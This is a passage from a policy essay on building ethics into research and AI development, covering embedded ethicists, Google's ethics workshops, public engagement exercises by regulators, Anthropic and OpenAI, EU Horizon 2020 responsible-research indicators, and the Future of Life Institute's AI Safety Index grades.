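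Breuer and colleagues tried a thorough form of embedding at the Technical University of Munich from 2020 to 2024. They joined a team of 19 junior and six senior researchers who were building GARMI, a humanoid robot to assist older people. The embedded group included social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and two of the robot builders. It paid the two builders from its own grant, and they introduced the rest of the group to their colleagues. The group met every week and joined the robot builders' planning meetings. It arrived two years after the work began, too late for the formative stage but before the first prototype was finished.

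The embedded researchers soon criticised the engineers' meetings with care workers. The engineers asked for feedback but spent much of the time showing videos and explaining that there was nothing to fear from the robot. The embedded researchers objected that this treated care workers as people to be won over, when care workers knew things about care that the engineers did not. The researchers arranged for three roboticists and three nursing experts to build Lego models of the future of care robotics, and later ran focus groups with care workers and the public.

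The clearest result was a data recorder. Discussions with the lawyers made the team realise that after an accident, someone would have to reconstruct what the robot had done, so the engineers proposed a device to store that information. The focus groups then persuaded the team that nurses and older people should also be able to understand the record, so the engineers added a visual display. Breuer and colleagues point out that people who do this kind of work seldom report clear practical effects, so a design feature that can be traced to these discussions is a useful example. The evidence is still the team's own account, although some of the engineers helped to write it.

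Members of the public in the focus groups kept bringing up superintelligence and robots replacing nurses altogether. The team considered both topics outside the scope of a study of assistance robots, though the social scientists found the digressions interesting in themselves. Superintelligence has little to do with GARMI, but whether robots will replace nurses is a question about the purpose of the research, and the focus groups raised it when the team already had funding to build the robot.

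### Ethics staff in technology companies

Google has used a lighter method. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 70 ethics workshops that reached about 1,000 people at the company between 2019 and 2025. Teams volunteered, and facilitators usually spent one or two days with each. The facilitators wrote a story about the future effects of the team's own technology and asked engineers to play users, regulators or people who might abuse it. The team then drew up commitments. When teams wrote these into their official goals or product specifications, ethics continued to come up in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little lasting effect.

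The facilitators' authority was fragile. In one workshop, a facilitator got the system's architecture wrong, and several engineers visibly lost interest until a more technical colleague corrected the mistake. In another, a senior manager spoke first and used ethics to justify decisions he had already made, while the junior engineers kept quiet. The facilitators began collecting written answers before anyone spoke, and by the afternoon the junior engineers were challenging him.

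Teams close to a launch tended to postpone taking part in the workshops, although that was when the workshops mattered most. Lange and colleagues also admit that presenting ethics as good for the product can make it harder to question the product. Most of them have worked at Google and they did not formally measure results, so their paper is better evidence of how such workshops go wrong than of how much good they do.

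Permanent ethics staff have had similar trouble. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their companies put product launches first, and ethics was hard to express in the metrics used to set company goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on. Those who raised a problem took a personal risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group.

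*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) recommends giving ethics staff and product teams shared goals within the company's official system, so that the work no longer depends on goodwill, and assigning engineers to the ethics team so that it can do more for itself. Neither measure protects the team from management. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in 2023, though it kept a central office for responsible AI. Technical safety teams depend on management in the same way. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved one that studied how to control future AI systems, less than a year after announcing it.

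A company can also have an ethicist design part of the product. The philosopher Amanda Askell was the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. It sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, and the company uses it in training them. This role carries far more influence than a workshop facilitator's, but it covers how a model behaves, not whether the company should build a more powerful one.

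### Capture, cover and the case for insiders

Critics have two main worries. One is capture, in which embedded staff come to see the project as their colleagues do, or keep quiet because they need those colleagues' cooperation. Breuer and colleagues review accounts by social scientists who avoided raising problems openly for fear of damaging their research, or who ended up producing reports for their hosts' grants and helping to commercialise the technology. The other is that a company can use its ethicist as cover, mentioning them whenever someone asks whether a product is responsible, whatever the ethicist thinks of it.

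There is some historical support for the critics' view. The sociologist Brian Wynne argues that social scientists were not the main reason why research on genetically modified crops changed course. He gives more weight to public controversy between about 1996 and 2004, during which protesters destroyed field trials. The Human Brain Project similarly changed direction in response to public controversy, though that controversy involved no vandalism.

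Defenders reply that outsiders come too late and know too little. An outside critic probably wouldn't have asked about the dry part of a dishwasher cycle. Even Stanford's review panel depends on what applicants choose to tell it. Outsiders who get the technical details wrong also lose their audience, as the facilitator at Google did.

Supporters and critics of embedding ethicists are each right about a different kind of decision. Embedded ethicists can improve choices within a project because they are present when those choices arise and understand them. They are badly placed to say that the project should not exist, because their access and often their salary depend on it. The danger that an embedded ethicist will shield a project from criticism is therefore greatest when a funder accepts one in place of independent review. Embedded ethicists and outside critics can help each other if the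 ethicists are free to publish, because the critics will then know more about what they are criticising.

### Setting up the post

Whoever funds an ethicist's post can usually end it. In Munich the embedded group had its own grant, divided equally among the participating departments, so none of them depended on the robot builders or on each other for money. A public funder could copy this by paying the ethicist's university directly. It would also have to require the technical team to admit the ethicist to its planning meetings, or it would be paying for another sister project. Setting aside 4% of a €2 million grant, in line with the Human Brain Project, would provide €80,000, enough for roughly a year of a junior researcher's time. Several small projects could share one person who spent 12 weeks with each.

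Deciding whom the ethicist should report to is harder. An ethicist who reports to the project leader has to take complaints about the leader's decisions to that same leader. But if the ethicist passes everything on to the funder, researchers will soon stop talking to the ethicist. One compromise is to keep ordinary conversations confidential and agree in advance on a short list of matters the ethicist must report, such as a new use of patients' data or signs that a model could help someone make a toxin.

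Giving the ethicist a veto has a similar drawback. Lange and colleagues report that some engineers wondered whether the facilitators would block their work because of something they said, even though the facilitators had no such power. Researchers would often give rehearsed answers to an ethicist with a veto, but they could easily ignore one who could only advise. A funder could instead give the ethicist the right to a written reply from the project leader within two weeks, and the right to take an unresolved objection to the panel that runs the stage gate. The panel could then stop the work, and researchers could still talk openly to the ethicist.

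An ethicist should join the team before the design is fixed, but a team with no design has little to discuss. Breuer and colleagues joined a project two years in and found it useful to have a prototype and specific uses to talk about. By then, however, the team was unlikely to reconsider whether older people needed a humanoid robot. A funder could pay for a few weeks of the ethicist's time while the team writes its proposal, then for regular sessions once there is something to test. The early weeks would cost little, but some of the money would go to projects that never win a grant.

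The ethicist's contract should protect dissent, because goodwill tends to fade when a launch is close. The host should not be able to end the post early, and the ethicist should be free to publish after a short check for confidential information. Appointing two people is safer than appointing one, since a lone critic is easy to isolate. Career rewards also matter. The doctoral students in Munich found joint work harder to fit in as they advanced, because their degrees required results in their own disciplines. In a company, the employer pays the ethicist and owns the information, so it would help if the ethicist reported to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch.

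A funder can often tell that an arrangement is failing well before the final report. The ethicist may hear about design decisions only after the meeting, the team may keep postponing sessions because of deadlines, or all the ethics reports may be due in the last few months, when nobody can act on them. A simple log of the decisions that the ethicist and the team have discussed is a useful check. The log should also record why the team kept to a plan, because six months without a change may mean that the team was already making good choices.

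For companies, *Minimum Viable Ethics* suggests counting how often managers approve a product update even though it exceeds a set limit on bias. A high count would mean that the ethics staff are finding problems but the people with the power to fix them are choosing not to.

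## Requiring public engagement that can affect a decision

An embedded ethicist can guess what people outside the laboratory would object to, but somebody still has to ask them. Funders call this public engagement, a term that covers everything from handing out leaflets to giving citizens control of a budget.

### Informing, consulting and sharing a decision

Suppose a research council plans to spend €20 million on AI tutors for primary schools. It informs the public if it sends researchers to explain the tutors to parents. It consults the public if it asks parents and teachers for their views and then decides alone. It shares the decision if parents and teachers can settle part of it, for example by voting as members of the panel that picks the topics or by allocating a fifth of the money.

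Informing people is acceptable when there is nothing left to decide. But it is misleading for an organisation to claim it consulted people when it only informed them, or to imply that they shared the decision when it only consulted them. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, made this complaint in 1969 with a "ladder" of eight levels of citizen participation. She classed both informing and consulting as tokenism, because officials keep all the power to decide. Her ladder suggests that more citizen control is always better, which is doubtful. For example, a panel of parents in charge of a budget might neglect children with rare disabilities, and nobody could vote the panel out.

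### How engagement became communication

The Commission wanted public engagement in Horizon 2020 to be a two-way exchange, but often researchers only passed information to the public. The contact point for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions said that involvement usually meant communication. Tabarés and colleagues suspect that this was because the programme encouraged its researchers to spend much of their time on science education.

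In nuclear research, engagement mostly meant spreading results. Some interviewees thought the public needed educating before it could take part, and one valued engagement because it had helped people accept the research. Tabarés and colleagues could not tell whether people in the field wanted engagement to improve their research or their reputation. In the environment line, some interviewees counted citizen science as a success because volunteers collected data and came to trust scientists more. A volunteer who measures air pollution for a project does useful work, but gains no more say over the project by doing it.

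Some calls for proposals had the same bias. Akca Prill, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnosis*, examined a 2017 topic on the bioeconomy, which covers products made from plants, animals and other biological resources. Most of the text was a complaint that citizens did not know enough about the bioeconomy and its benefits. The request for a "two-way dialogue" came only at the end of the last sentence.

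Applicants also had a good reason to write about communication, the weakest form of engagement, because they could earn points for it. Novitzky and colleagues found RRI largely missing from the award criteria, but from 2016, evaluators judging a project's impact had to consider the quality of its plans to "communicate the project activities to different target audiences". No criterion required them to consider whether those audiences could change anything.

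In security research, engagement narrowed in who took part as well as in what they did, and "citizens" often turned out to mean officials and companies. Akca Prill and colleagues quote the work programme for 2014 and 2015, which said that security needed the cooperation of "all stakeholders" and that the programme would therefore address companies and institutions. Citizens had a larger role in research on radicalisation and cybercrime, and a few projects worked with them on community policing. In border security research, they appeared only as people subject to the controls. Officials and companies know a lot about border checks, but they lack the experience of a traveller whom a scanner wrongly flags. Engagement in transport research was similarly aimed at industry, researchers, educators and policymakers but not at civil society.

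Health research did better, with citizens, patient groups and other outsiders helping to shape the scientific agenda in 17% of its projects, according to Akca Prill and colleagues. That figure does not measure how much influence they had.

### Why the food programme did better

The food line came closest to involving outsiders in the research itself, through its multi-actor approach. The European Commission's *What is the Multi-actor approach (MAA)?* explains that farmers, foresters, advisers, businesses and others must contribute practical knowledge, rather than serve as objects of study, from the drafting of the proposal to the end of the project. Spreading results or "listening to the views of a board of stakeholders" does not meet this requirement.

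The multi-actor approach began as a rival to RRI. Duponcel (2018), in *The Multi-Actor approach in Societal Challenge 2 of Horizon 2020*, explains that the Commission's agriculture department, where he worked, considered RRI "too light" and so "sneaked" a reference to the multi-actor approach into the Horizon 2020 law. The department managed €1.5 billion of the food line's budget, and two thirds of that went to multi-actor projects.

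The requirement was hard for applicants to miss because it appeared in the topics they were applying for. Akca Prill and colleagues count 9 such topics out of 50 in the first work programme, 37 out of 90 in the second and 27 out of 60 in the third. EIP-AGRI (2017), an EU network for innovation in farming, counts 31 in the third, with a planned budget of €500 million for more than 80 projects. The network also helped researchers find farmers to work with. PNO Consultants, which helps clients win grants, wrote about the requirement in *Multi-actor approach essential in Horizon 2020 Work Programme 'Food Security'* (2017).

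It is less certain that evaluators gave points for it. Tabarés and colleagues report that RRI reached the food line's award criteria, but they drew on an earlier and more detailed study by Akca Prill and colleagues, which found no separate incentive to include RRI in a proposal. The earlier study says only that a team without suitable partners might have lost marks for the quality of its implementation, and that nobody could check this with the available data. It is also inconsistent, since its detailed chapter on food calls RRI "less likely" to be in the evaluation criteria, while its summary says that RRI "likely" was. Food's reputation as the one line where RRI reached the award criteria may therefore come from a copying error.

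The requirement in the call probably mattered more than any points, and it has since become stricter. In its food and environment work programme for 2026 and 2027, the European Commission (2025) makes the multi-actor approach an eligibility condition for the topics that use it. A proposal has to meet seven requirements, including a balanced choice of partners and a method for keeping non-scientists involved throughout. This eligibility rule is unusual because somebody has to judge whether the involvement is "genuine and sufficient", which is much harder than checking where a company has its headquarters.

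Duponcel reports that multi-actor projects also attracted more newcomers to Horizon 2020 than other projects, 48% against 30%. But he admits that coordination takes time, that international projects make it harder, and that scientists get no credit for it in their career evaluations. He says running computer simulations is much easier than spending an evening with a group of farmers who first need to see why the research matters to them.

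The main limitation for anyone copying the approach is that it can leave out people who are affected by a project but don't use its results. The Commission's key actors are "essentially the (end-)users" of those results, and one of its aims is to speed up the acceptance of new solutions. Akca Prill and colleagues cite an evaluation that found campaign groups, regulators and consumers among those least often involved directly. In farming, the user is often the person who bears the consequences, but in AI the two are frequently different people. For example, welfare offices are the users of software that detects benefit fraud, so a project could satisfy all seven requirements by working closely with them without ever meeting a claimant.

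### Designing engagement for AI research

#### Choose a question that is still open

The research council with €20 million for AI tutors could ask the public how to divide it between, for example, tutors for all pupils, tools for children with dyslexia, and tests of whether the tutors already on sale help anyone learn. It could also ask whether the money should go to something other than AI. Most of these options are no longer available once the council has published the topics, or fixed the areas in advance as the EU did with its missions. The council should also publish a list of what it has already decided, so that people don't spend time arguing about those questions.

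Engaging the public early gives people the most influence over research but the least to discuss. A better method for training AI models might be used in tutoring software, weapons or drug discovery, and its inventors don't know which. Without a product to react to, people tend to discuss AI in general, or films about it, which gives a funder little to act on.

A discussion at this stage can still work if it compares fairly concrete options. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the British funder that later adopted the four process dimensions, held workshops with about 40 members of the public before writing a call for research proposals on nanotechnology for healthcare. The participants compared several possible applications. They liked those that would help people prevent illness or detect it early, and were warier of devices that would diagnose and treat a disease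 inside the body without the patient or doctor deciding anything. The council used their views to shape the call.

When research has no particular application, it makes more sense to ask a panel about conditions than about uses. The panel could discuss what tests a model should pass before its developers let anyone download it, who should see the results, and which findings should bring the project back to the panel. People can form considered views on these questions without predicting how the model will be used.

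#### Choose who takes part

| Participants | What speaks for them | What speaks against them |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the public | Nobody can pack the panel, and most members have no position to defend | Few of them may be affected, and the panel disperses afterwards |
| Affected groups | They know consequences that others overlook | They may disagree among themselves, and funders tend to ask the same few people |
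| Organised interests, such as unions, companies and campaign groups | They have expertise and can check later whether the funder kept its word | They represent their members or owners, and the richest can attend every meeting |

Random selection can leave small groups off a panel, even though it seems the fairest method. If 2% of people have a certain disability, a random panel of 40 has about a 45% chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places for such a group, but one or two people will still find it hard to persuade the rest of the panel.

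A reasonable compromise is to let a random sample of the public write the advice after hearing from affected people and organised interests. This uses what lobbyists know without letting them write the conclusions. But if a project will mostly affect one group, that group should do more than give evidence. Deaf people, for example, have a stronger claim to shape research on sign-language software than a cross-section of the hearing public.

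#### Brief them, and record what they say

People who have never thought about a technology give quick answers that a little information can change. A briefing helps, but whoever writes it can influence their answers. An AI company explaining its own product, for example, will probably emphasize the benefits. The funder can reduce this problem by having both supporters and critics approve the briefing, and by letting participants choose some of the experts they question.

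Participants should write the advice themselves and publish it before the funder responds. Otherwise officials can turn "do not fund this" into "participants stressed the need for care". The advice should also include minority views and the number of people who held them. Facilitators like consensus, but a 22 to 18 split gives the funder important information about how the wider public may react.

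#### Oblige the funder to answer

The easiest way to give advice some force is to require funders to reply to it. The person who controls the budget would have three months to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons, and would report a year later on what happened. The funder could still reject everything, but it would have to give its reasons publicly, where journalists, campaign groups and legislators could judge them.

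A binding vote gives participants more power, and it suits questions where any option would be acceptable, such as how to divide money among worthwhile topics. It is harder to justify for decisions that could harm people who did not take part, because a randomly chosen panel is not accountable to anyone. The duty to reply leaves responsibility with an official or minister whom others can hold to account.

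Public engagement can cost little compared with the research. Paying 40 people €150 a day for four days comes to €24,000. Even if venues, travel and facilitators brought the total to €200,000, that would be 1% of the council's €20 million. Researchers would probably mind the delay of several months more than the cost.

### What regulators and AI companies did with public advice

In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped to organise two citizens' juries on AI, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The most accurate AI systems are often the hardest to explain, so the jurors considered how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation when AI is used to diagnose strokes, match donated kidneys to patients, screen job applicants or decide whether to offer an offender rehabilitation. They generally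 preferred accuracy for the two medical uses but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice, partly because a person who knows the reasons can challenge them.

The regulator and the Alan Turing Institute were drafting guidance on explaining AI decisions. The final version, published in 2020, told organisations to fit explanations to the context, much as the jurors had suggested. The regulator had also consulted industry, so this advice can't be credited to the juries alone. But the regulator put the question to the jurors while it was still open, and could act on their answer.

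Anthropic ran its best-known exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. They asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants voted online on one another's proposals and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The organisers combined the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

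Anthropic then trained two small research models, one on each constitution. They performed about equally well on language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise to the rules for its Claude 3 models, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. This was a real change, but a small one given that 1,000 people took part, and the company alone chose which principle to add. For the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic described feedback from outside experts but no second public vote.

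In 2023, OpenAI awarded ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input to AI. One team asked about 500 Americans what values should guide a chatbot's answers on subjects such as abortion. OpenAI said in advance that the results would not be binding. In early 2024, it set up a small team to build on them.

The next exercise had more effect. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked possible answers to difficult requests and explained their choices. The company compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and explained why it had declined others. For example, it declined to loosen its rules on tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale political targeting.

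Publishing that explanation is close to what a duty to reply would require, but OpenAI does it voluntarily and can stop at any time. Both companies also asked only how a chatbot should behave. They did not ask about the decisions with the most money at stake, which are whether to train a more capable model, how quickly to release it and what evidence of safety to require first.

### The charge of participation-washing

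Critics call it participation-washing when an organisation uses public involvement to make a decision look more democratic than it was. Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues applied the term to machine learning in 2020. They pointed out that many people already participate in AI by labelling data and correcting errors, often without knowing it or being paid, and that this gives them no power. They also warned that organisations can use short consultations to take people's ideas and give them nothing in return.

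The charge applies quite well to some of Horizon 2020, particularly the security documents that listed companies under the heading of citizens. It applies less well to the two AI companies, which published their methods and changed something. But a company that picks the question, the participants, the date and the recommendations it will follow still gets the publicity, with almost no risk of having to act on what it hears.

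Some critics conclude that people should refuse to take part until they share the decision. This is sometimes right, because a boycott can deny a bad project the approval its organisers want. But under a general rule of refusal, the British jurors would have stayed away because they had no vote on the guidance, and the regulator would have heard mostly from organisations that use AI. A fairer test is whether the organisers could receive an answer they do not want, and whether they would have to respond to it in public. People can ask for both in writing before they agree to attend.

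### Can lay people judge technical risk?

Many scientists think that public engagement on dangerous research is a mistake because the public can't assess the danger. They are right about part of the problem. Whether an AI model gives useful help to someone making a toxin is a factual question that specialists have to answer with experiments. Forty members of the public with a four-day briefing will not improve on the specialists' estimate, and a confident speaker could easily mislead them. The tests may also be too sensitive to show to the public.

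But an estimate of risk doesn't settle what to do about it. Suppose specialists conclude that publishing a model would speed up research on a rare disease by two years and slightly raise the chance of a deliberate poisoning. They can't determine from their expertise whether the benefit is worth the risk, or whether the trade-off is fair to the people who might be poisoned. The British juries dealt with this type of question, and could see that a stroke patient and a rejected job applicant want different things from a neural network without knowing how one works.

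The division is less clear when specialists disagree. If one group thinks a disaster is a hundred times more likely than another does, a public panel cannot determine who is right, but it can still advise on how cautious to be while nobody knows. Specialists have no special authority on that question, and their careers may depend on continuing the work.

### Why good engagement can leave the risk unchanged

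Suppose a funder follows every step for a biology model. A well-briefed panel hears from patients, security specialists and small laboratories, and votes 31 to 9 to let anyone download the model, because restricting it would favour rich institutions. The funder agrees and publishes its reasons. The decision gains process legitimacy, because many people who opposed the release accept that the process was fair, but the model is still as useful to a poisoner as it was before the panel met.

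A panel drawn from one country may accept a danger that falls mostly on people in other countries, who had no chance to take part. Once a panel has approved a project, its critics may also find it harder to be heard, even if they have new evidence.

A funder that wants both legitimacy and safety therefore needs a separate technical review that can stop the work, and the public panel should not be able to overrule that review. The panel can help decide what the reviewers look for and how much risk they tolerate. If the reviewers later find the model is more dangerous than the panel was told, the funder should suspend access and put the question to the panel again.

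## Measuring whether anything changed

A funder can count the citizens' panels it has held, the ethicists it has paid and the projects that have passed a stage gate without knowing whether any of the research changed as a result. The Commission had this problem with RRI. It wanted evidence that the policy worked, and the easiest evidence to collect was about the six keys.

### An attempt to keep the wider idea

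In early 2014 the Commission asked a group of experts, chaired by Roger Strand of the University of Bergen, to propose indicators for the keys. *Indicators for promoting and monitoring Responsible Research and Innovation* (Strand, Spaapen and colleagues, 2015) added sustainability and social justice to try to keep the wider idea. Under social justice, for example, a funder could count the projects that had changed their methods so that more people would benefit.

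The group suggested about 100 indicators and called its framework "a toolbox more than a tick box". Each network of researchers, companies and others would pick the indicators that suited its work and could use written accounts as well as numbers. The group thought people would accept monitoring more readily if they had helped to design it.

The group's most useful advice for an AI funder concerns ethics. Officials had been counting the proposals that declared an ethical issue, went to a full ethics assessment or included a work package on ethics. The group rejected these counts because they mostly measured administrative habits and the way applicants wrote proposals. A rise in declared issues might mean riskier research, more cautious applicants or a new application form. The group preferred to count the proposals that had to change substantially after an ethics review. It also wanted funders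 to document any change in research priorities that resulted from discussing whether the research was acceptable.

The group left its specific indicators for the two added criteria out of its main table because some needed more research and others would have cost too much to monitor. In *Locomotive breath*, their personal account of the work, Strand and Spaapen describe how little of the report had entered policy by 2019.

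### Thirty-six indicators for 28 countries

MoRRI, the Commission's monitoring project, ran from September 2013 to March 2018. *Monitoring the evolution and benefits of responsible research and innovation in Europe* (Peter, Maier and colleagues, 2018) lists its 36 indicators. Gender equality and public engagement had ten each, open access six, science education four, and ethics and governance three each. Sustainability and social justice had none. Every indicator described a whole country, so that the Commission could compare the 28 member states.

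| Indicator | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research organisations with a gender equality plan | How common such plans are | Whether women get jobs, or whether anyone follows the plan |
| Use of public engagement as a criterion for judging proposals | Whether funders say they consider it | How much it counts, or whether the public influenced any research |
| Share of research organisations with an ethics committee or integrity office | Whether somebody has the job of reviewing research | Whether the reviewers ever changed or stopped a project |
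| Share of publications that are free to read | How much research people can read without paying | Whether anyone outside research uses it, or whether publishing it was wise |

The gender figures show that having a procedure in place can be a poor indicator of the result it is meant to produce. Gender equality plans were most common in northern and western Europe, but women made up a larger share of researchers and authors in eastern Europe. Germany was near the top for plans and near the bottom for women's share of authors, and Latvia was the reverse. Peter and colleagues suggest that countries with plenty of women in science may have seen less need for plans.

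A low score can also reflect a different way of organising the same work. Only a minority of Swedish universities had an ethics committee, but Swedish law had required separate regional boards to review the ethics of research on people since 2004.

The indicator that came closest to measuring power was MoRRI's index of citizens' participation and influence in decisions about research. But MoRRI built it from a survey of organisations interested in science and society, so it measures their opinions about citizens' influence rather than whether anyone changed a decision.

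The data were also weak. Only 18% of the universities and 14% of the public research organisations that MoRRI contacted answered its surveys, and those with something to report were probably more likely to reply. Eleven of the 36 indicators relied entirely on data from 2013 or earlier, so they could not reflect any effect of Horizon 2020, which began in 2014. MoRRI's *The evolution of Responsible Research and Innovation in Europe* (2018) acknowledges that some of the data were four to seven years old.

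None of the 36 indicators measured the policy's impact on society. Peter and colleagues explain that such effects can take years to appear and are hard to trace to a particular cause. They recommend that future monitoring look more closely at individual institutions and at whether funders' priorities match what people need. A successor project, SUPER MoRRI, relied less on numbers. According to Leiden Madtrics' *A monitoring and evaluation framework for responsibility in R&I*, the project treated evaluation as a chance for people to discuss what they value and why.

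### How counting narrowed the policy

Comparing 28 countries requires data that all of them record in roughly the same way. Countries can report committees, plans and publications, but nobody keeps a national register of research that a team dropped after talking to the people it would affect. The monitoring reports therefore included what could be counted and presented it as the state of responsible research in each country. An institution that wanted to look responsible had a reason to set up a committee, but would get no credit for dropping a bad project.

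Strand and colleagues give an example of what a count based on the keys would miss. One Horizon 2020 call on food asked applicants to consider people's nutritional needs, eating habits and tastes. This fitted the purpose of RRI quite well because it started from people's needs, but it did not belong under any of the keys as officials usually understood them.

The narrowing also affected the conclusions. Peter and colleagues write that their data show RRI had "taken root across Europe". But the same project's survey had found that most researchers with Horizon 2020 grants did not know the concept. Both can be true only if RRI means having measures such as ethics committees and gender plans, many of which existed for other reasons.

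Owen and colleagues argue that performance indicators tied RRI ever more closely to the keys, despite the expert group's efforts. But measurement cannot have started the focus on the keys, since the Commission had chosen them by 2012. MoRRI's final results came out in May 2018, too late to influence most of Horizon 2020. The indicators more likely strengthened a narrow definition that officials already found convenient, and made it harder to argue for a wider one without numbers to support it.

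The keyword score from Novitzky and colleagues measures the language in each project's published objectives. It takes little effort to apply to thousands of projects, and it can reveal a gap. If hardly any project in a health programme mentions patients, somebody should find out why. But a team writes its objectives before it does the research, so the score cannot reflect anything the team changed later. Evaluators could now use a language model to analyse all of a project's reports instead of counting words in its summary, but they would still depend on the team's own description of its work.

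### Five things an AI funder could measure

An AI funder or regulator has better options than vocabulary, but the more informative measures tend to take longer or cost more.

| What to measure | Example | How easily people can game it | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money and staff for safety testing | Easily, by giving existing work a new label | When the budget is set |
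| Procedures completed | Projects that passed an ethics review | Easily, by doing the minimum | Within months |
| Decisions changed | Experiments redesigned after a review | With some effort, by inventing or exaggerating changes | During the project |
| Research direction | Share of all grants that go to safety or to neglected users | Fairly easily, unless outsiders classify the grants | Once the grants are awarded, though a trend takes years |
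| Harm or risk | Accidents, or how much a model helps someone make a toxin | With difficulty, though people can hide accidents or choose easy tests | Weeks for a test, often many years for harm |

Inputs such as money and staff are worth measuring because tasks seldom get done without them. But a company could reclassify the cost of its customer-support filters as safety spending and report a large increase without hiring anyone. A funder can make this harder by asking the company to name its safety posts and checking what the people in them do.

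To evaluate its review procedures, a funder can test the reviewers as well as count the reviews. It could occasionally add an invented proposal with a serious hidden flaw, such as a medical dataset that leaves out everyone over 70, and see whether the panel notices. A panel that misses most of these flaws provides little protection, even if it finishes every review on time. A funder could not do this often, though, because expert reviewers are scarce.

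The number of decisions changed is the measure closest to what RRI was supposed to achieve at project level. To check that a review changed a decision, the funder needs a dated plan from before the review, the revised plan and the reason for the change. Without the first plan, a team can present something it always intended to do as a response to criticism. Teams may also leave an obvious fault in the proposal so that they can get credit for correcting it. Even if the count is honest, a low number might mean that the reviewers were timid or that the plans were good. To find out which, the funder can give a second panel a few of the proposals that passed unchanged.

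Only the funder can measure research direction properly, because it sees all the grants, but it also has a reason to make its record look good. If it counts any project that makes software more reliable as "AI safety", the reported safety share of its budget can double without any new grants. Outsiders should therefore define the categories before the funder awards any grants, and classify the projects without knowing what the funder hopes to find.

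Harm is the most important measure but the hardest to use. Strand and colleagues note that a research idea can take up to 15 years to find an application, by which time many others have contributed to the result. A rare disaster may never happen even without a precaution, so ten years without one don't prove that the precaution worked. Even common harms go uncounted unless somebody has to report them. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the US government's Super Intelligence Force assigned an official to set up incident reporting only in October 2026.

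Tests of risk give earlier answers. A funder could have specialists compare how far people get on a dangerous task with and without a model's help, both before and after the developer adds a safeguard. These tests cover only the dangers somebody thought of, but they measure risk much more directly than a list of topics that reviewers discussed, such as the one Stanford's panel compiled.

### One programme, several verdicts

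Suppose a funder supports 20 projects on AI in biology. Sixteen of the proposals use the right vocabulary about society and ethics. All 20 projects complete a review, and three teams then change their plans. One rewrites a consent form, and another translates its app into a second language. Only the third reduces a research risk, by withholding part of a model that could help someone design a toxin.

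The programme scores 80% on vocabulary, 100% on procedures, 15% on decisions changed and 5% on risks reduced. Someone could therefore make it look successful or unsuccessful by choosing which of these figures to report, without saying anything inaccurate.

Now compare it with a second invented programme of the same size, whose applicants write less about responsibility.

| Measure | First programme | Second programme | Which ranks higher |
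|---|---|---|---|
| Projects using the right vocabulary | 16 | 7 | First |
| Share of budget for responsibility work | 3% | 1% | First |
| Projects that completed a review | 20 | 12 | First |
| Projects that changed a plan after review | 3 | 5 | Second |
| Projects that test existing AI instead of building more | 2 | 6 | Second |
| Projects where a change reduced a risk | 1 | 1 | Neither |

The first programme does better on everything the funder can count early, and the second does better on decisions and direction. They tie on risk only because the table counts each reduction equally. If the second programme's team deleted some patients' names from a spreadsheet, that was worth doing, but it reduced risk far less than withholding a tool for designing toxins would. A funder that cares about risk therefore has to judge how much each reduction matters, not just count them.

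The numbers are also too small to rank the programmes confidently. If the first 20 projects are a fair sample of what the review usually achieves, three changes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%. The second programme's rate, based on five changes, is well within that range.

Judging projects by their vocabulary could even lead the funder to choose the wrong ones. Suppose the team that withheld part of its model was among the four that did not use the right words. If the funder gave its next grants only to applicants who used those words, it would turn away the one team that had reduced a risk.

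### Grading frontier AI developers

Outsiders have much less information about companies than a funder has about its own grants. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to compare companies anyway. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It publishes the index twice a year, hoping that companies will improve their practices to protect their reputations.

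The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute collected research papers, company policies, news reports and other public material, and companies could add information by answering a survey. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, used this evidence to grade the companies against 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives the overall results and those for two of the areas. "Existential safety" concerns whether companies are prepared for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

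| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

The obvious criticism is that the index largely grades documents. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, more than any other area. A company could raise its grade by publishing a policy it already follows, which would help outsiders but make no model safer. A company that tested carefully but published little would do badly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

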